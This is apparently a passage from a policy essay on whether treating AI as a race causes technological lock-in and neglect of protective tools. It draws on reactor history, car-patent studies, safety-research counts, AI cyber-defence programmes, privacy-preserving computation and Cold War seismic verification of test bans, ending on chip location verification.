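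The rival reactors' safety advantage is partly established. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and a large light-water core can melt within hours if its cooling fails, as happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. Some gas-cooled designs contain so much heat-absorbing graphite that the fuel warms slowly and sheds its heat on its own. In 2023 engineers cut off the active cooling at a plant of this type in Shidao Bay, China, and both reactors cooled down by themselves. But each produces only about a tenth as much electricity as a big light-water reactor. Other graphite reactors have been dangerous, including those at Windscale and Chernobyl.

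The evidence that the rival reactor designs can compete on cost is weak. Britain ordered a gas-cooled station at Dungeness in 1965 and got no electricity from it until 1983. The plant at Shidao Bay took nine years to build. But engineers have built the dominant design hundreds of times and the rivals only a few times. If lock-in theory is right, the rivals would look expensive now even if they would have been cheaper with the same amount of practice, so today's prices can't show which design would have been cheaper.

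The Cold War influenced the choice of light water reactors in two ways that are hard to separate. The Navy needed submarine reactors because of a real military rivalry, and probably would have developed light water without any talk of a race in nuclear power. The hurry to open a civilian plant came more from concern about prestige. Under less pressure to finish early, the commission might have tried several designs at full scale before utilities committed to one. A similar worry for AI is that the customers in the greatest hurry will pay for early development, and everyone else will then buy a design suited to those customers.

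### Car makers and their past patents

A single history can't show how strong such effects usually are. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, measured them across the car industry. They sorted patents into clean ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and dirty ones, for internal combustion engines. To leave out trivial inventions, they kept only those patented in the United States, Europe and Japan, which left 6,419 clean patents and 18,652 dirty ones. They followed 3,412 patent holders, mostly companies, from 1986 to 2005.

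Aghion and his co-authors wanted to know how fuel prices affect invention by car makers. All car makers face similar oil prices, but fuel taxes differ between countries, and each company expects to sell in different countries. Aghion and his co-authors therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, giving more weight to countries where it had taken out more patents before 1986. When a company's fuel price was 10 per cent higher, it produced about 10 per cent more clean patents and 6 per cent fewer dirty ones. General concern about the climate might have caused both changes, but then we would expect higher electricity prices to go with more clean patents too, and they went with fewer.

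A company's past patents also affected what it patented next. A 10 per cent larger stock of clean patents led to about 3 per cent more new clean patents. The same increase in its dirty stock led to 5.6 per cent more new dirty patents but only 1.4 per cent more clean ones. A company also produced fewer clean patents when other companies had more dirty patents in the countries where its inventors worked. These estimates account for lasting differences between companies, so they don't just reflect some companies' constant preference for one kind of technology.

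Aghion and his co-authors simulated when the stock of clean inventions would overtake the dirty stock. At 2005 fuel prices, this would happen well after 2030. A permanent 40 per cent price rise, which is large but similar to the one in the 1990s, would bring the date forward to 2020. If the tax causing that rise also slowed economic growth by a quarter of a percentage point a year, the date would be delayed by only two years.

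Path dependence in the car industry was strong, but prices and policy could still change the industry's direction after a century of petrol engines. There were about 10 clean patents for every 100 dirty ones in the 1980s, and 60 for every 100 by 2005. In 2024 more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide were electric or plug-in hybrids, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2025*.

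AI laboratories probably also tend to continue the kind of research they already do. A company with years of experience in training ever larger models has staff, software and data centres suited to that work, so it would find building the next large model easier than starting a new line of security research. Protective research might also suffer because fewer people nearby do it. However, nobody has estimated how strong these effects are in AI, and companies in such a young field have had less time to become set in one direction.

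### A temporary push and the cost of delay

If past inventions make the next ones easier, a government may not have to pay for a change of direction forever. In *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012) modelled an economy that can use clean or dirty inputs. When the two are close enough substitutes, temporary taxes and subsidies can move researchers to clean technology permanently, because it eventually becomes the more profitable field without further support. The best policy combines a carbon tax with research subsidies, so that the tax can be lower than if it were used alone. Delay makes the later transition longer, with slow growth while it lasts, because the dirty technology keeps improving in the meantime.

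In Arthur's example of two technologies, A and B, a government that wants buyers to choose B has to spend more if it waits while they buy A. If it starts with the first buyer, it has to offer a subsidy of just over 6, because A is worth 10 to that buyer and B is worth 4. Each purchase improves B, so the subsidy falls by 0.3 per buyer and is no longer needed after 20 buyers. The total cost is about 63. If the government waits until a hundred people have bought A, the first subsidy has to be 16 and the payments have to continue for 54 buyers. The total is then about 435, nearly seven times as much.

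A large temporary subsidy can succeed where a small permanent one fails. If the government offered 5 to every buyer of B from the start, each would get 9 from B and 10 from A, so they would all still choose A and nobody would collect the subsidy. This is what Arthur meant when he argued that standard tax and subsidy policies would have trouble undoing lock-in.

This result applies to AI only where technologies replace each other, such as a chip that can prove what it has computed and one that can't, or an AI tool that people direct and an autonomous agent that does the same job. A software audit doesn't replace the model it examines, so better audits would not draw customers away from models, and funders might have to support audits indefinitely. Research subsidies may also be less reliable than the theory suggests. To their surprise, Aghion and his co-authors found that public research money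 had no measurable effect on clean car patents, although fuel prices had a clear effect.

### How common is costly lock-in?

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history matters but doubt that it often traps people in bad technology. They distinguish three kinds of persistence. A choice may last and do no harm, as when somebody parts their hair on the left for life. It may turn out badly for reasons nobody could have known at the time. Or people may have known of a better option that was worth switching to and failed to adopt it. Only the third kind shows a market failure, and in *Path Dependence* (1998) they report finding no convincing case of it in private markets.

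The QWERTY keyboard is the best-known example that Liebowitz and Margolis dispute. Paul David, an economic historian, argued in 1985 that typists were stuck with an inferior layout from the 1870s. In his account, people didn't learn the layout August Dvorak designed in the 1930s because Dvorak machines were rare, and the machines stayed rare because people didn't learn the layout. David repeated a claim that retraining would pay for itself within about ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis traced most of the evidence for Dvorak's layout to Dvorak himself. He had supervised a US Navy study often cited in its favour, which they judged to be rigged. Other studies found little or no advantage. They add that if retraining paid for itself so quickly, large firms with many typists would have switched without waiting for anyone else.

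Betamax video recorders had a two-year head start over VHS. But VHS tapes were longer, and when the American company RCA launched a four-hour VHS machine in 1977, it outsold Betamax within months. Picture quality was about the same, although people often say that VHS beat a better format because it happened to get ahead. On this account, the market quickly left an early standard once a better one appeared.

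They also criticise Arthur's example itself. If buyers know that a hundred people will eventually join them, they can see that B is the better choice. If somebody owns B, perhaps through a patent, the owner can pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. A hundred buyers gain 1,885 in total from B and 1,495 from A, so B's owner can afford to offer early adopters more than A's owner can. The example works only because B starts worse and improves faster, which need not be common.

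The criticism of QWERTY is convincing, so it is not a good example for showing that lock-in does harm. The objection that foresight can prevent lock-in is weaker. Arthur argued that expectations about other buyers can make lock-in worse, because people adopt a technology sooner if they expect it to win. The single-race framing is such an expectation. If investors, engineers and governments all believe that the largest general model will win, each has a reason to prepare for that outcome, whether or not a different kind of AI would have served them better.

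The argument about owners also depends on who is harmed by a poor choice. A person who buys the wrong video recorder is worse off, so somebody can profit by selling them a better one. The owner of a protective tool can't charge everyone who benefits from it. In the reactor case, the early customer was the Navy, and the law limited what operators would owe their neighbours after an accident. Liebowitz and Margolis acknowledge that their reasoning is less secure outside markets, where the state controls the proceeds or people can't make enforceable deals.

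Still, their distinction is a useful test for AI. Critics have to point to a better alternative that people knew about and could have adopted at a reasonable cost. They can probably show that people knew about alternatives, because proposals for checkable hardware already exist. It is still unclear whether people could have adopted most of these proposals at a reasonable cost.

### What would be hard to change in AI?

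Hardware has already influenced the direction of AI research. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that ideas often succeed because they suit the available chips and software, whatever their merits. Researchers had the main methods for training neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were too slow for them. Graphics processors, which engineers had developed for video games, were very good at the calculations that neural networks need. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later researchers matched that result with two processor cores and four graphics processors.

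Hardware may be holding back fully homomorphic encryption, as it did neural networks for decades. The encryption needs exact arithmetic on very large numbers, whereas AI chip makers have moved towards faster, less precise arithmetic. But the hardware choices that held back neural networks had nothing to do with them and did not require a race. Hooker's account is evidence that hardware can hold an idea back for a long time, and that the idea can recover.

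Chips don't stay in use for long. Nvidia said in 2024 that it would release new AI chips every year instead of every two, and in 2025 Amazon cut the expected life of some of its servers from six years to five because AI technology was moving so fast. A chip maker that left out a verification feature this year could add it to a later generation. Nvidia's leading AI chips have supported a form of attestation since the generation launched in 2022, which suggests that the industry hasn't closed off the option of building verification into chips.

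Growth in computing power also reduces the share supplied by older chips. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips was doubling about every ten months. If this continued, and inspectors could verify what every new chip had been doing from some date onward, older chips would supply at most an eighth of the total thirty months later. But that eighth would equal all the computing power Nvidia's chips provided at the starting date, and a developer who wanted to hide a project could buy or rent some of it. Better training methods would also make those older chips more useful.

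Data centre buildings last longer than the chips inside them. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. If verification turns out to need sealed racks, monitored network links or access for foreign inspectors, it will cost less to provide for these during construction than to add them later. Nobody has retrofitted a large data centre in this way, so the size of the saving is unknown.

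People often cite the internet as a warning against adding protection late. In a 1988 paper, *The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, David Clark, one of the internet's architects, listed the designers' goals in order of importance. Among the detailed goals, keeping communication going when parts of the network failed came first, accounting for who used its resources came last, and security was not on the list. Clark wrote that a different order would have produced an entirely different network.

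Yet engineers have since repaired some of these omissions but not others. In 2015 Firefox users loaded fewer than half of their web pages over encrypted connections. That year Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began giving away the certificates that websites need for encryption, and browser makers later started to warn people about sites without it. By 2020 Firefox users loaded about four-fifths of their pages over encrypted connections. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses has had a standard for digital signatures since the 1990s, but most owners of names still don't use it.

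A website that switches to encryption protects its visitors at once, but signing a domain name helps only if network operators check the signature, and they have little reason to check while few owners sign. Verification tools for AI are more like signatures, because a laboratory gains little from being the only one to prove its claims. Making the tools cheaper might therefore not be enough to get laboratories to use them.

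AI-written code could make it much cheaper to switch away from some established technologies. Microsoft's engineers have found that about 70 per cent of the security flaws the company fixes each year come from mistakes in handling memory, which are easy to make in the programming languages C and C++. Safer languages have existed for years, but rewriting so much old code was too expensive. In December 2025 Galen Hunt, a senior engineer at Microsoft, announced a goal of eliminating the company's C and C++ by 2030 with the help of AI, at a million lines per engineer per month. He soon clarified that this was a research project and that Microsoft was not rewriting Windows. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so the target looks less far-fetched.

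The same agents reduce dependence on one maker's chips, since much of the work of changing chips is rewriting software. Anthropic already runs its models on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and in October 2025 it announced plans to use up to a million of Google's chips. Arbel and Tokson noted that customers of AI companies have also been quick to change models. Lock-in therefore looks weak among AI models, moderate in the software that runs them, and strongest in buildings and in standards that many organisations have to adopt together.

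Making code easier to write doesn't shorten a negotiation between governments, and only partly shortens the design of a chip. Hooker estimated that a new chip takes two to three years to develop. In Gan's model, racing laboratories get through the riskiest stretch of development in 18 months. If real development moves at a similar pace, a chip feature that takes the industry three years to add would be missing for the whole period when inspectors most needed it.

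## Have defensive and privacy tools for AI been neglected?

Some protective tools take years to build and spread, so it matters whether enough people are working on them now. Critics of the race often point to the small share of AI research or money that goes to safety. That share depends heavily on what people count, and a small share does not prove that the race has crowded out protective work. The share could be small because the work is difficult, or because few people would pay for it even if nobody had described AI as a race.

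### What the counts include

Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. The share on AI safety rose from 0.5 per cent in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, or from about 35 papers a year to nearly 1,300. At ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, about 8 per cent of the papers accepted in 2026 concerned safety. This growth came while talk of an AI race was spreading through Washington and the AI industry. If the single-race framing had simply drawn researchers away from safety, the share should have fallen, though the framing may still have slowed its growth.

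*Still a drop in the bucket*, by the emerging-technology research group ETO, gives a much lower figure, about 2 per cent of all AI research between 2018 and 2023, even though it defined safety very broadly. Its data are older, and it compared safety with AI research of every kind, most of which never appears at the leading conferences. Safety papers were cited more often, averaging 28 citations each against 16 for AI papers in general.

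A bigger problem with these counts is that few of the papers are about protective tools. Silva defined safety as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, and counted research on privacy loss as ethics, a category that safety has since overtaken. If researchers moved from privacy to alignment, the safety share would rise while privacy work shrank. Silva complains that the growth has neglected people whom AI already harms. Only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers. Of more than 2,300 safety papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, only three were about biological risk, though specialists in that subject mostly publish elsewhere.

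The companies' early publications help to explain why some kinds of safety research grow and others don't. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Better ways of training models on human feedback accounted for 39 per cent, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, for 24 per cent. None was about using untrusted models safely or about risks from AI systems interacting with one another. Delaney and colleagues pointed to reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products as incentives. Training on human feedback began as a safety technique but also makes chatbots more helpful, so a company would pay for it anyway.

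Companies have since published on some of the missing subjects, and the old count omitted their unpublished research. By design, it also left out both AI used to strengthen computer security and tools that help governments oversee AI, two of the main things critics of the race want more of.

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a more recent count, has a different weakness because it covers only what companies choose to publish. It classified the same three companies' publications by title and found the safety share rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling steadily at Anthropic. A reader of the paper objected that leading laboratories rarely publish research that improves their best models. A laboratory that publishes its safety work and hides its capability work will look more careful than it is. The falling share at Anthropic may mean only that the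 company now publicises its coding products more.

The contrast is greatest in funding. The main philanthropic funders of AI safety gave a little over $500 million in 2025, on a rough count, and expected to give more than three times as much in 2026. Private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), more than 500 times the philanthropic total. The comparison is less informative than it looks, because much of the investment pays for computing power and some pays for the companies' own safety and security teams. Patents are also a poor guide, since people who build defensive software often give it away. Venture capital goes to tools with customers. Google agreed in 2025 to buy Wiz, a company that secures cloud systems, for $32 billion, so at least one kind of protection attracts money easily.

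Staff numbers are mostly guesswork. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field, estimated that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety and governance in 2025, but his count excludes most security engineers.

Computing power might be the best measure, but the laboratories do not routinely publish how they divide it. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that extra chips for safety research could come from customers as well as from capability research. In his model, taking them from customers, and taking more of them early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent without delaying any new capability. These are model results, not measurements, but they suggest another reason for a low safety share, which is that even a laboratory that did not care about being first might sell its spare chips to customers instead of using them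 for safety research.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

Defensive software has the best record. In 2023 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest to build systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and each team's system had to find them, show they were real and write patches. DARPA (2024) reports that the whole contest had a prize fund of $29.5 million and that the systems in the 2024 semifinal found 22 planted flaws and patched 15. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that a year later the systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted.

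The whole prize fund was about a ten-thousandth of one year's private AI investment in the United States. The contest also relied on the companies that are supposedly taking effort away from defence, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave the finalists $350,000 in credit for their language models. This supports the argument that some protective tools need frontier models, although a small public prize was enough to get those models used for defence.

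Getting people to use the results was harder. DARPA offered another $1.4 million to finalists who repaired important software outside the contest. By March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects and earned $830,000, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not see how the system would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others wanted help but couldn't get permission. The tools already existed and were cheap or free, so neither their price nor a shortage of AI researchers explains the delay.

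AI companies have begun giving defenders early access to their strongest models. OpenAI started one such scheme in February 2026 (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). In April, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release and gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. Within about a month, these organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

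This is almost literally differential technology development, since defenders get a capability before attackers do. But the head start lasts only until somebody releases a comparable model without good safeguards, and Anthropic expected many companies to have such models soon. Rivalry helped produce a powerful defensive tool, but it also shortened the time that only defenders would have it.

Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of what happened to the flaws it found.

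| Stage, up to 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without a check | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

Maintainers have patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck is much more critical. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. He also traced 442 entries in the official catalogue of security flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5 per cent of the year's total, and found that attackers had used only two of them.

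Some of this criticism is weak. The ledger figure is much lower than the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, notes that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project. They would miss any fixes that Microsoft or Cisco quietly made to its own products. The low number of attacks could mean that the flaws were useless to attackers, or that defenders fixed or concealed them in time. Garrity's point about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, is stronger. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service and rated six as minor. In cases like this, volunteers do the checking that the company has not done.

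Flaws get fixed much faster when the code's owner does the repairs. Anthropic's business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws within three weeks of getting a tool for scanning their own software. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), reviewers using its security product marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed between March and June. OpenAI also reports 500,000 fixes, but that figure deserves less weight because software judged whether the flaws were fixed.

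Microsoft is the most visible case. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, reports that it fixed 570 flaws in July 2026, about 620 in August and roughly 972 in September. He credits AI and regards this as a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. Kovacs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*, reported that the number reached 1,413 in October. Attackers were already using one of the October flaws, and a patch protects only those who install it, so a record number of fixes shows that defenders are busy but doesn't necessarily mean that computers are safer.

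Open-source projects are short of people. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard which found that fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90 per cent of the new code in 94 per cent of the widely used projects studied. Several efforts now pay other people to sort bug reports for maintainers. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. According to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026), Red Hat, which sells support for open-source software, has repaired 400 flaws through its own project. OpenAI pays security researchers to work with maintainers, and a first five-day effort led to dozens of accepted patches.

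AI cyber defence is hard to describe as neglected, because it has paying customers and benefits directly from better models. But it lacks money for the unpaid people who maintain widely used code, a problem that existed long before the AI race. The race makes this problem more urgent, because the same models make it easier to find flaws to attack. If attackers' abilities are growing faster than maintainers' capacity to write patches, defence can keep expanding and still fall behind.

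### Biological defence has a different customer

A software company can release a patch overnight, but a new vaccine has to go through laboratory work, trials and manufacturing. Governments are the main customers for many of these products, because few people will pay in advance for protection against a disease that doesn't exist yet.

AI has already helped with one defence, the screening of DNA orders for dangerous sequences. In October 2025, Microsoft scientists and their collaborators reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that screening software often missed them. They had worked with the makers of that software on an update, after which the software caught on average 97 per cent of the variants most likely to remain dangerous. The update doesn't help with companies that don't screen orders, and no federal law required American companies to do so at the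 time.

Private money for biological defence has increased a little. In autumn 2025 Valthos, which builds software to detect and respond to biological threats, announced $30 million from investors including OpenAI's startup fund. OpenAI also led a $15 million investment in Red Queen Bio, which designs treatments against threats that AI might help create. These investments are small examples of crowding in, since an AI company was funding defences against a danger its own industry may be increasing.

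Public money moved much further in the other direction. In August 2025 the US health department began winding down 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, worth almost $500 million. These vaccines are valuable in an emergency because manufacturers can adapt them quickly to a new virus. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, said they did not protect well against respiratory infections such as Covid-19 and flu. Many scientists disagreed, but the dispute had nothing to do with beating China to AGI.

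Biological defence therefore lags more clearly than software defence, mainly because its largest customer has become less willing to buy. The race could also have contributed by taking up officials' attention, but there is no sign of this in the cancelled projects.

### Three ways to protect data

Anyone who sends a question to an AI model on someone else's computer normally has to trust the computer's owner. The three main ways to reduce the need for that trust differ enormously in overhead.

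With hardware isolation, the model runs in a trusted execution environment, which users can check by attestation. The computer decrypts the user's question only inside this sealed area, so the calculation runs at close to normal speed. Most of the slowdown comes from encrypting data that moves between the main processor and the graphics processor. When Jianwei Zhu and colleagues tested Nvidia's H100 chip in 2024, most typical requests to a language model ran less than 7 per cent slower, and large models hardly slowed down at all.

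Homomorphic encryption lets a remote machine compute on a question without ever decrypting it. Each encrypted number contains a little random noise that hides its value. Every calculation increases the noise, and multiplication does so quickly. Before the noise makes the answer unreadable, the computer has to refresh the encrypted number by running the decryption procedure on it while it is still encrypted. A language model needs a huge number of multiplications, so the computer has to do this many times. The model also uses functions that the encryption cannot compute directly, so engineers approximate them. In late 2025 researchers presented Cerium, a system that took 134 seconds on several graphics processors for one encrypted run of a model with eight billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A single graphics processor can run the same model unencrypted in a fraction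 of a second.

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. For a language model, the operator first publishes a short fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without disclosing them. The operator then turns the model's calculation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of limited size can agree at only a few points, so a user who checks them at a random point will almost certainly detect a false result. In 2024, a system called zkLLM could produce such a proof for one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. The proof shows which model gave the answer, but does not by itself hide the user's question from the operator.

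| Method | Whom the user still has to trust | Cost with a language model | Examples of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware isolation | The chip maker, and whoever has physical access to the machine | Usually under 7 per cent slower (2024) | Apple, Google and Meta for some AI features |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody, as far as secrecy is concerned | 134 seconds for one run of a small model (2025) | Apple for small look-ups, such as identifying a landmark in a photo |
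| Zero-knowledge proof | The operator, to keep the question private | Up to 15 minutes for one run (2024) | Google for age checks; blockchains |

Apple introduced the first large service based on hardware isolation in 2024. Its phones send requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log that researchers can inspect. Meta followed in 2025 with a system for summarising WhatsApp messages, and Google later that year with one for features on its Pixel phones. Nvidia sells the chips that make such services practical for other companies.

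Apple has spent much less than its competitors on frontier models and advertises its phones as private, so its early lead fits the critics' account. But Google, which is competing hard in AI, built something similar about a year and a half later. Competition for phone users probably explains both decisions better than views about AGI do. AI developers also worry about theft, and in 2025 Anthropic published work on using isolation to protect its models and customers' data.

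In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack in which someone with physical access to a server could extract secret keys from Intel and AMD's isolation systems using equipment costing under $1,000. The attacker could then forge the signed statements that users rely on. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent such physical attacks. A cloud company that guards its buildings may reduce the risk, but then the user is trusting the cloud company again.

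Homomorphic encryption lags mostly because it is technically difficult. Cryptographers proposed it in 1978, but nobody found a complete method until Craig Gentry did in 2009, well before the present AI race. Funding still affects its progress. DARPA has paid for the design of specialized chips for it since 2021, and Zama, a French company that develops it, raised $57 million in 2025. But Zama sells largely to blockchain companies, which need to hide small calculations and can accept delays that would make a chatbot useless.

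Zero-knowledge proofs give the best reason to doubt that technical difficulty is the whole explanation. Ethereum developers want these proofs so that computers can confirm a block of transactions without repeating the work. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the time needed to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds during 2025, and the cost fell 45-fold. A committed customer helped make a very slow method practical for one purpose within about a year. Language models require far more calculation than blocks, so a similar push might not make proofs cheap for chatbots. Still, few people are paying for such proofs in AI, and more buyers would probably bring the cost down. The race may contribute to the lack of buyers, since companies competing on speed are unlikely to choose a method that makes their models thousands of times slower, but an ordinary competitive market would discourage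 them too.

### What the Action Plan asked for

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats AI as a race in its title, but it also includes protective work. It proposed a programme led by DARPA, with the National Science Foundation and the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to improve interpretability, control and resistance to attempts to trick a model. It called for AI systems in safety-critical uses to be secure by design and able to detect tampering, and recommended a centre through which companies could share warnings about AI-related threats. It also recommended that every institution with federal research funding buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. The plan's export controls and checks on the location of chips belong with verification.

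The single-race framing did not keep protective tools out of the government's main AI strategy. Fear of a rival could be a reason to want models that nobody can sabotage. But the strategy was a list of recommendations with no budget of its own, so money for the work had to come from Congress or existing agency funds.

The evidence on money is mixed. Two months before the plan appeared, the White House asked Congress to cut the National Science Foundation's budget by more than half, while protecting AI research from the worst of the cuts. Congress refused most of the reduction. The government's civilian cybersecurity agency lost about a third of its staff during 2025, just as the plan gave its parent department more to do. An earlier presidential order required new rules on screening DNA by August 2025, but the deadline passed without them. The largest change in biological defence that summer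 was the cancellation of the vaccine projects, less than two weeks after the plan came out.

CAISI received some of the access its role requires. In 2026, OpenAI worked with it to test GPT-5.5 and a cybersecurity version before release, and briefed other federal offices on its plans. Such access costs the government much less than a research programme or a vaccine.

Brookings reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $4.3 billion in 2024 to $90.7 billion in 2026, or 98.9 per cent of the federal total. Potential value is the most the government might pay, so actual spending may be far lower. Some of these contracts may pay for protection, as DARPA's contest did, but the department's total doesn't show how much because it combines targeting software with software that checks for tampering. If talk of an AI race has helped protective work in Washington,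 it has probably done more for the kinds the military needs than for vaccines or hospital security, which depend on departments that hold almost none of the money.

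## Has the race held back verification tools or paid for them?

If competition leads rivals to fund any protective tool, it should be verification, since they have little reason to take each other's word. The United States spent heavily on verification at the height of its rivalry with the Soviet Union. This counts against the claim that racing deprives protective work of funding, although what the United States bought, and when, makes the evidence less clear.

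### Earthquake science for a test ban

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating an end to nuclear tests. Instruments could detect explosions in the air or under water from far away, but a bomb buried deep enough could be detected only by the shaking it caused, which resembles an earthquake's. Richards and Zavales (1996) report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* that the experts had data from only one fully contained underground test, which the United States had carried out in Nevada in September 1957. Soviet delegates thought 100 to 110 monitoring posts would be enough. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to detect and identify 90 per cent of explosions of one kiloton or more. The delegates settled on a British plan for 160 to 170 posts on land, intended to monitor explosions of five kilotons.

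Distrust affected the choice of instruments and operators. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so distant stations should all record upward movement first, whereas an earthquake moves the ground down first at some stations. Western experts refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, because a technician could reverse the reading by switching a few wires. The historian Kai-Henrik Barth wrote in *Physics Today* in 1998 that Soviet and American scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data.

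The Pentagon began a research programme called Vela in September 1959, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). In May 1960, President Eisenhower announced a major expansion. *Vela Uniform* (Bates, 1961), a report from the time, gives the programme's purpose as supporting the test-ban negotiations. Spending on Vela Uniform, the branch that dealt with underground explosions, rose from $10 million in one fiscal year to a rate of about $66 million in the next.

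The National Academies' *Major Federal Earthquake Programs* reports that total federal spending on seismology rose nearly sixtyfold, from about $500,000 in 1957 to almost $30 million in 1961. The 1961 total is well below Bates's figure, probably because Vela Uniform also paid for things such as test explosions. Even this lower total is worth about $300 million in today's prices.

The money bought satellites, large arrays of seismometers, research on how to inspect suspicious sites, and a worldwide network of identical seismographs. According to *The Genesis of the Global Seismographic Network*, the network had about 115 stations at its peak in the early 1970s, spread across most of the non-communist world. It let seismologists locate many more earthquakes, and their maps helped establish the theory of plate tectonics. Barth's history, *The Politics of Seismology* (2003), describes how the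 test-ban debate turned a small academic field into a large one with close military ties.

Washington did all this both to be able to verify a test ban and to gather intelligence about foreign tests, which it would have needed without any treaty. The treaty probably accounts for much of the jump, because the government was spending only half a million dollars a year on seismology in 1957, when the rivalry was already intense, though there were hardly any underground tests to listen for then. The research on inspection is better evidence of the treaty's effect, because it is of little use to a government that doesn't expect its rival to let inspectors in.

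Seismic monitoring improved too late for the 1963 treaty. The three governments banned tests in the air, in space and under water but allowed them underground, partly because seismology seemed inadequate. By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests as well as the United States had wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the network planned in Geneva. Richards and Zavales estimate that with that network, monitoring would have been about ten times better than the Americans had asked for. By then the nuclear powers were testing underground about once a week, and they carried out more than 1,500 such tests over three decades. Negotiators did not agree on the text of a complete ban until 1996.

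Federal support for seismology began to fall in 1964, once Vela Uniform was meeting its research goals. According to the National Research Council, the main Pentagon budget for seismic research dropped from $31 million in 1970 to $8 million in 1979. Rivalry continued throughout that decade but did not guarantee a steady budget.

### What an AI inspector would need to know

Inspectors can't count AI progress the way they counted missiles, so most proposals for an AI treaty start with the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes an approach in which governments would choose a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which somebody could break the agreement, and verify how everyone uses computing power beyond it. Inspectors would need to know where the chips are, what they have computed, and whether the training run a developer declares is the real one.

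Location is the simplest to check. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal, the chip replies with coded proof of its identity, and the server times the reply. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that this can show that the chip is no further away than its intended buyer. Suppose a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Even at the speed of light, a signal could travel no more than 1,500 kilometres each way in that time, so the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away.

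A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delays. A smuggler who extracted the chip's secret key could also answer from a machine near the server. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another method, in which chips regularly confirm that their neighbours are still there. A thief would then have to move the whole group, though the check shows only that the chips are together, not where they are.

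All of these readings are reliable only if nobody has tampered with the hardware. Engineers can put chips in enclosures that visibly break when opened, or add sensors that erase a chip's secret keys if someone drills into it. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, write that checks on computing would need to resist physical tampering or have a fallback, such as spot checks on chip shipments.

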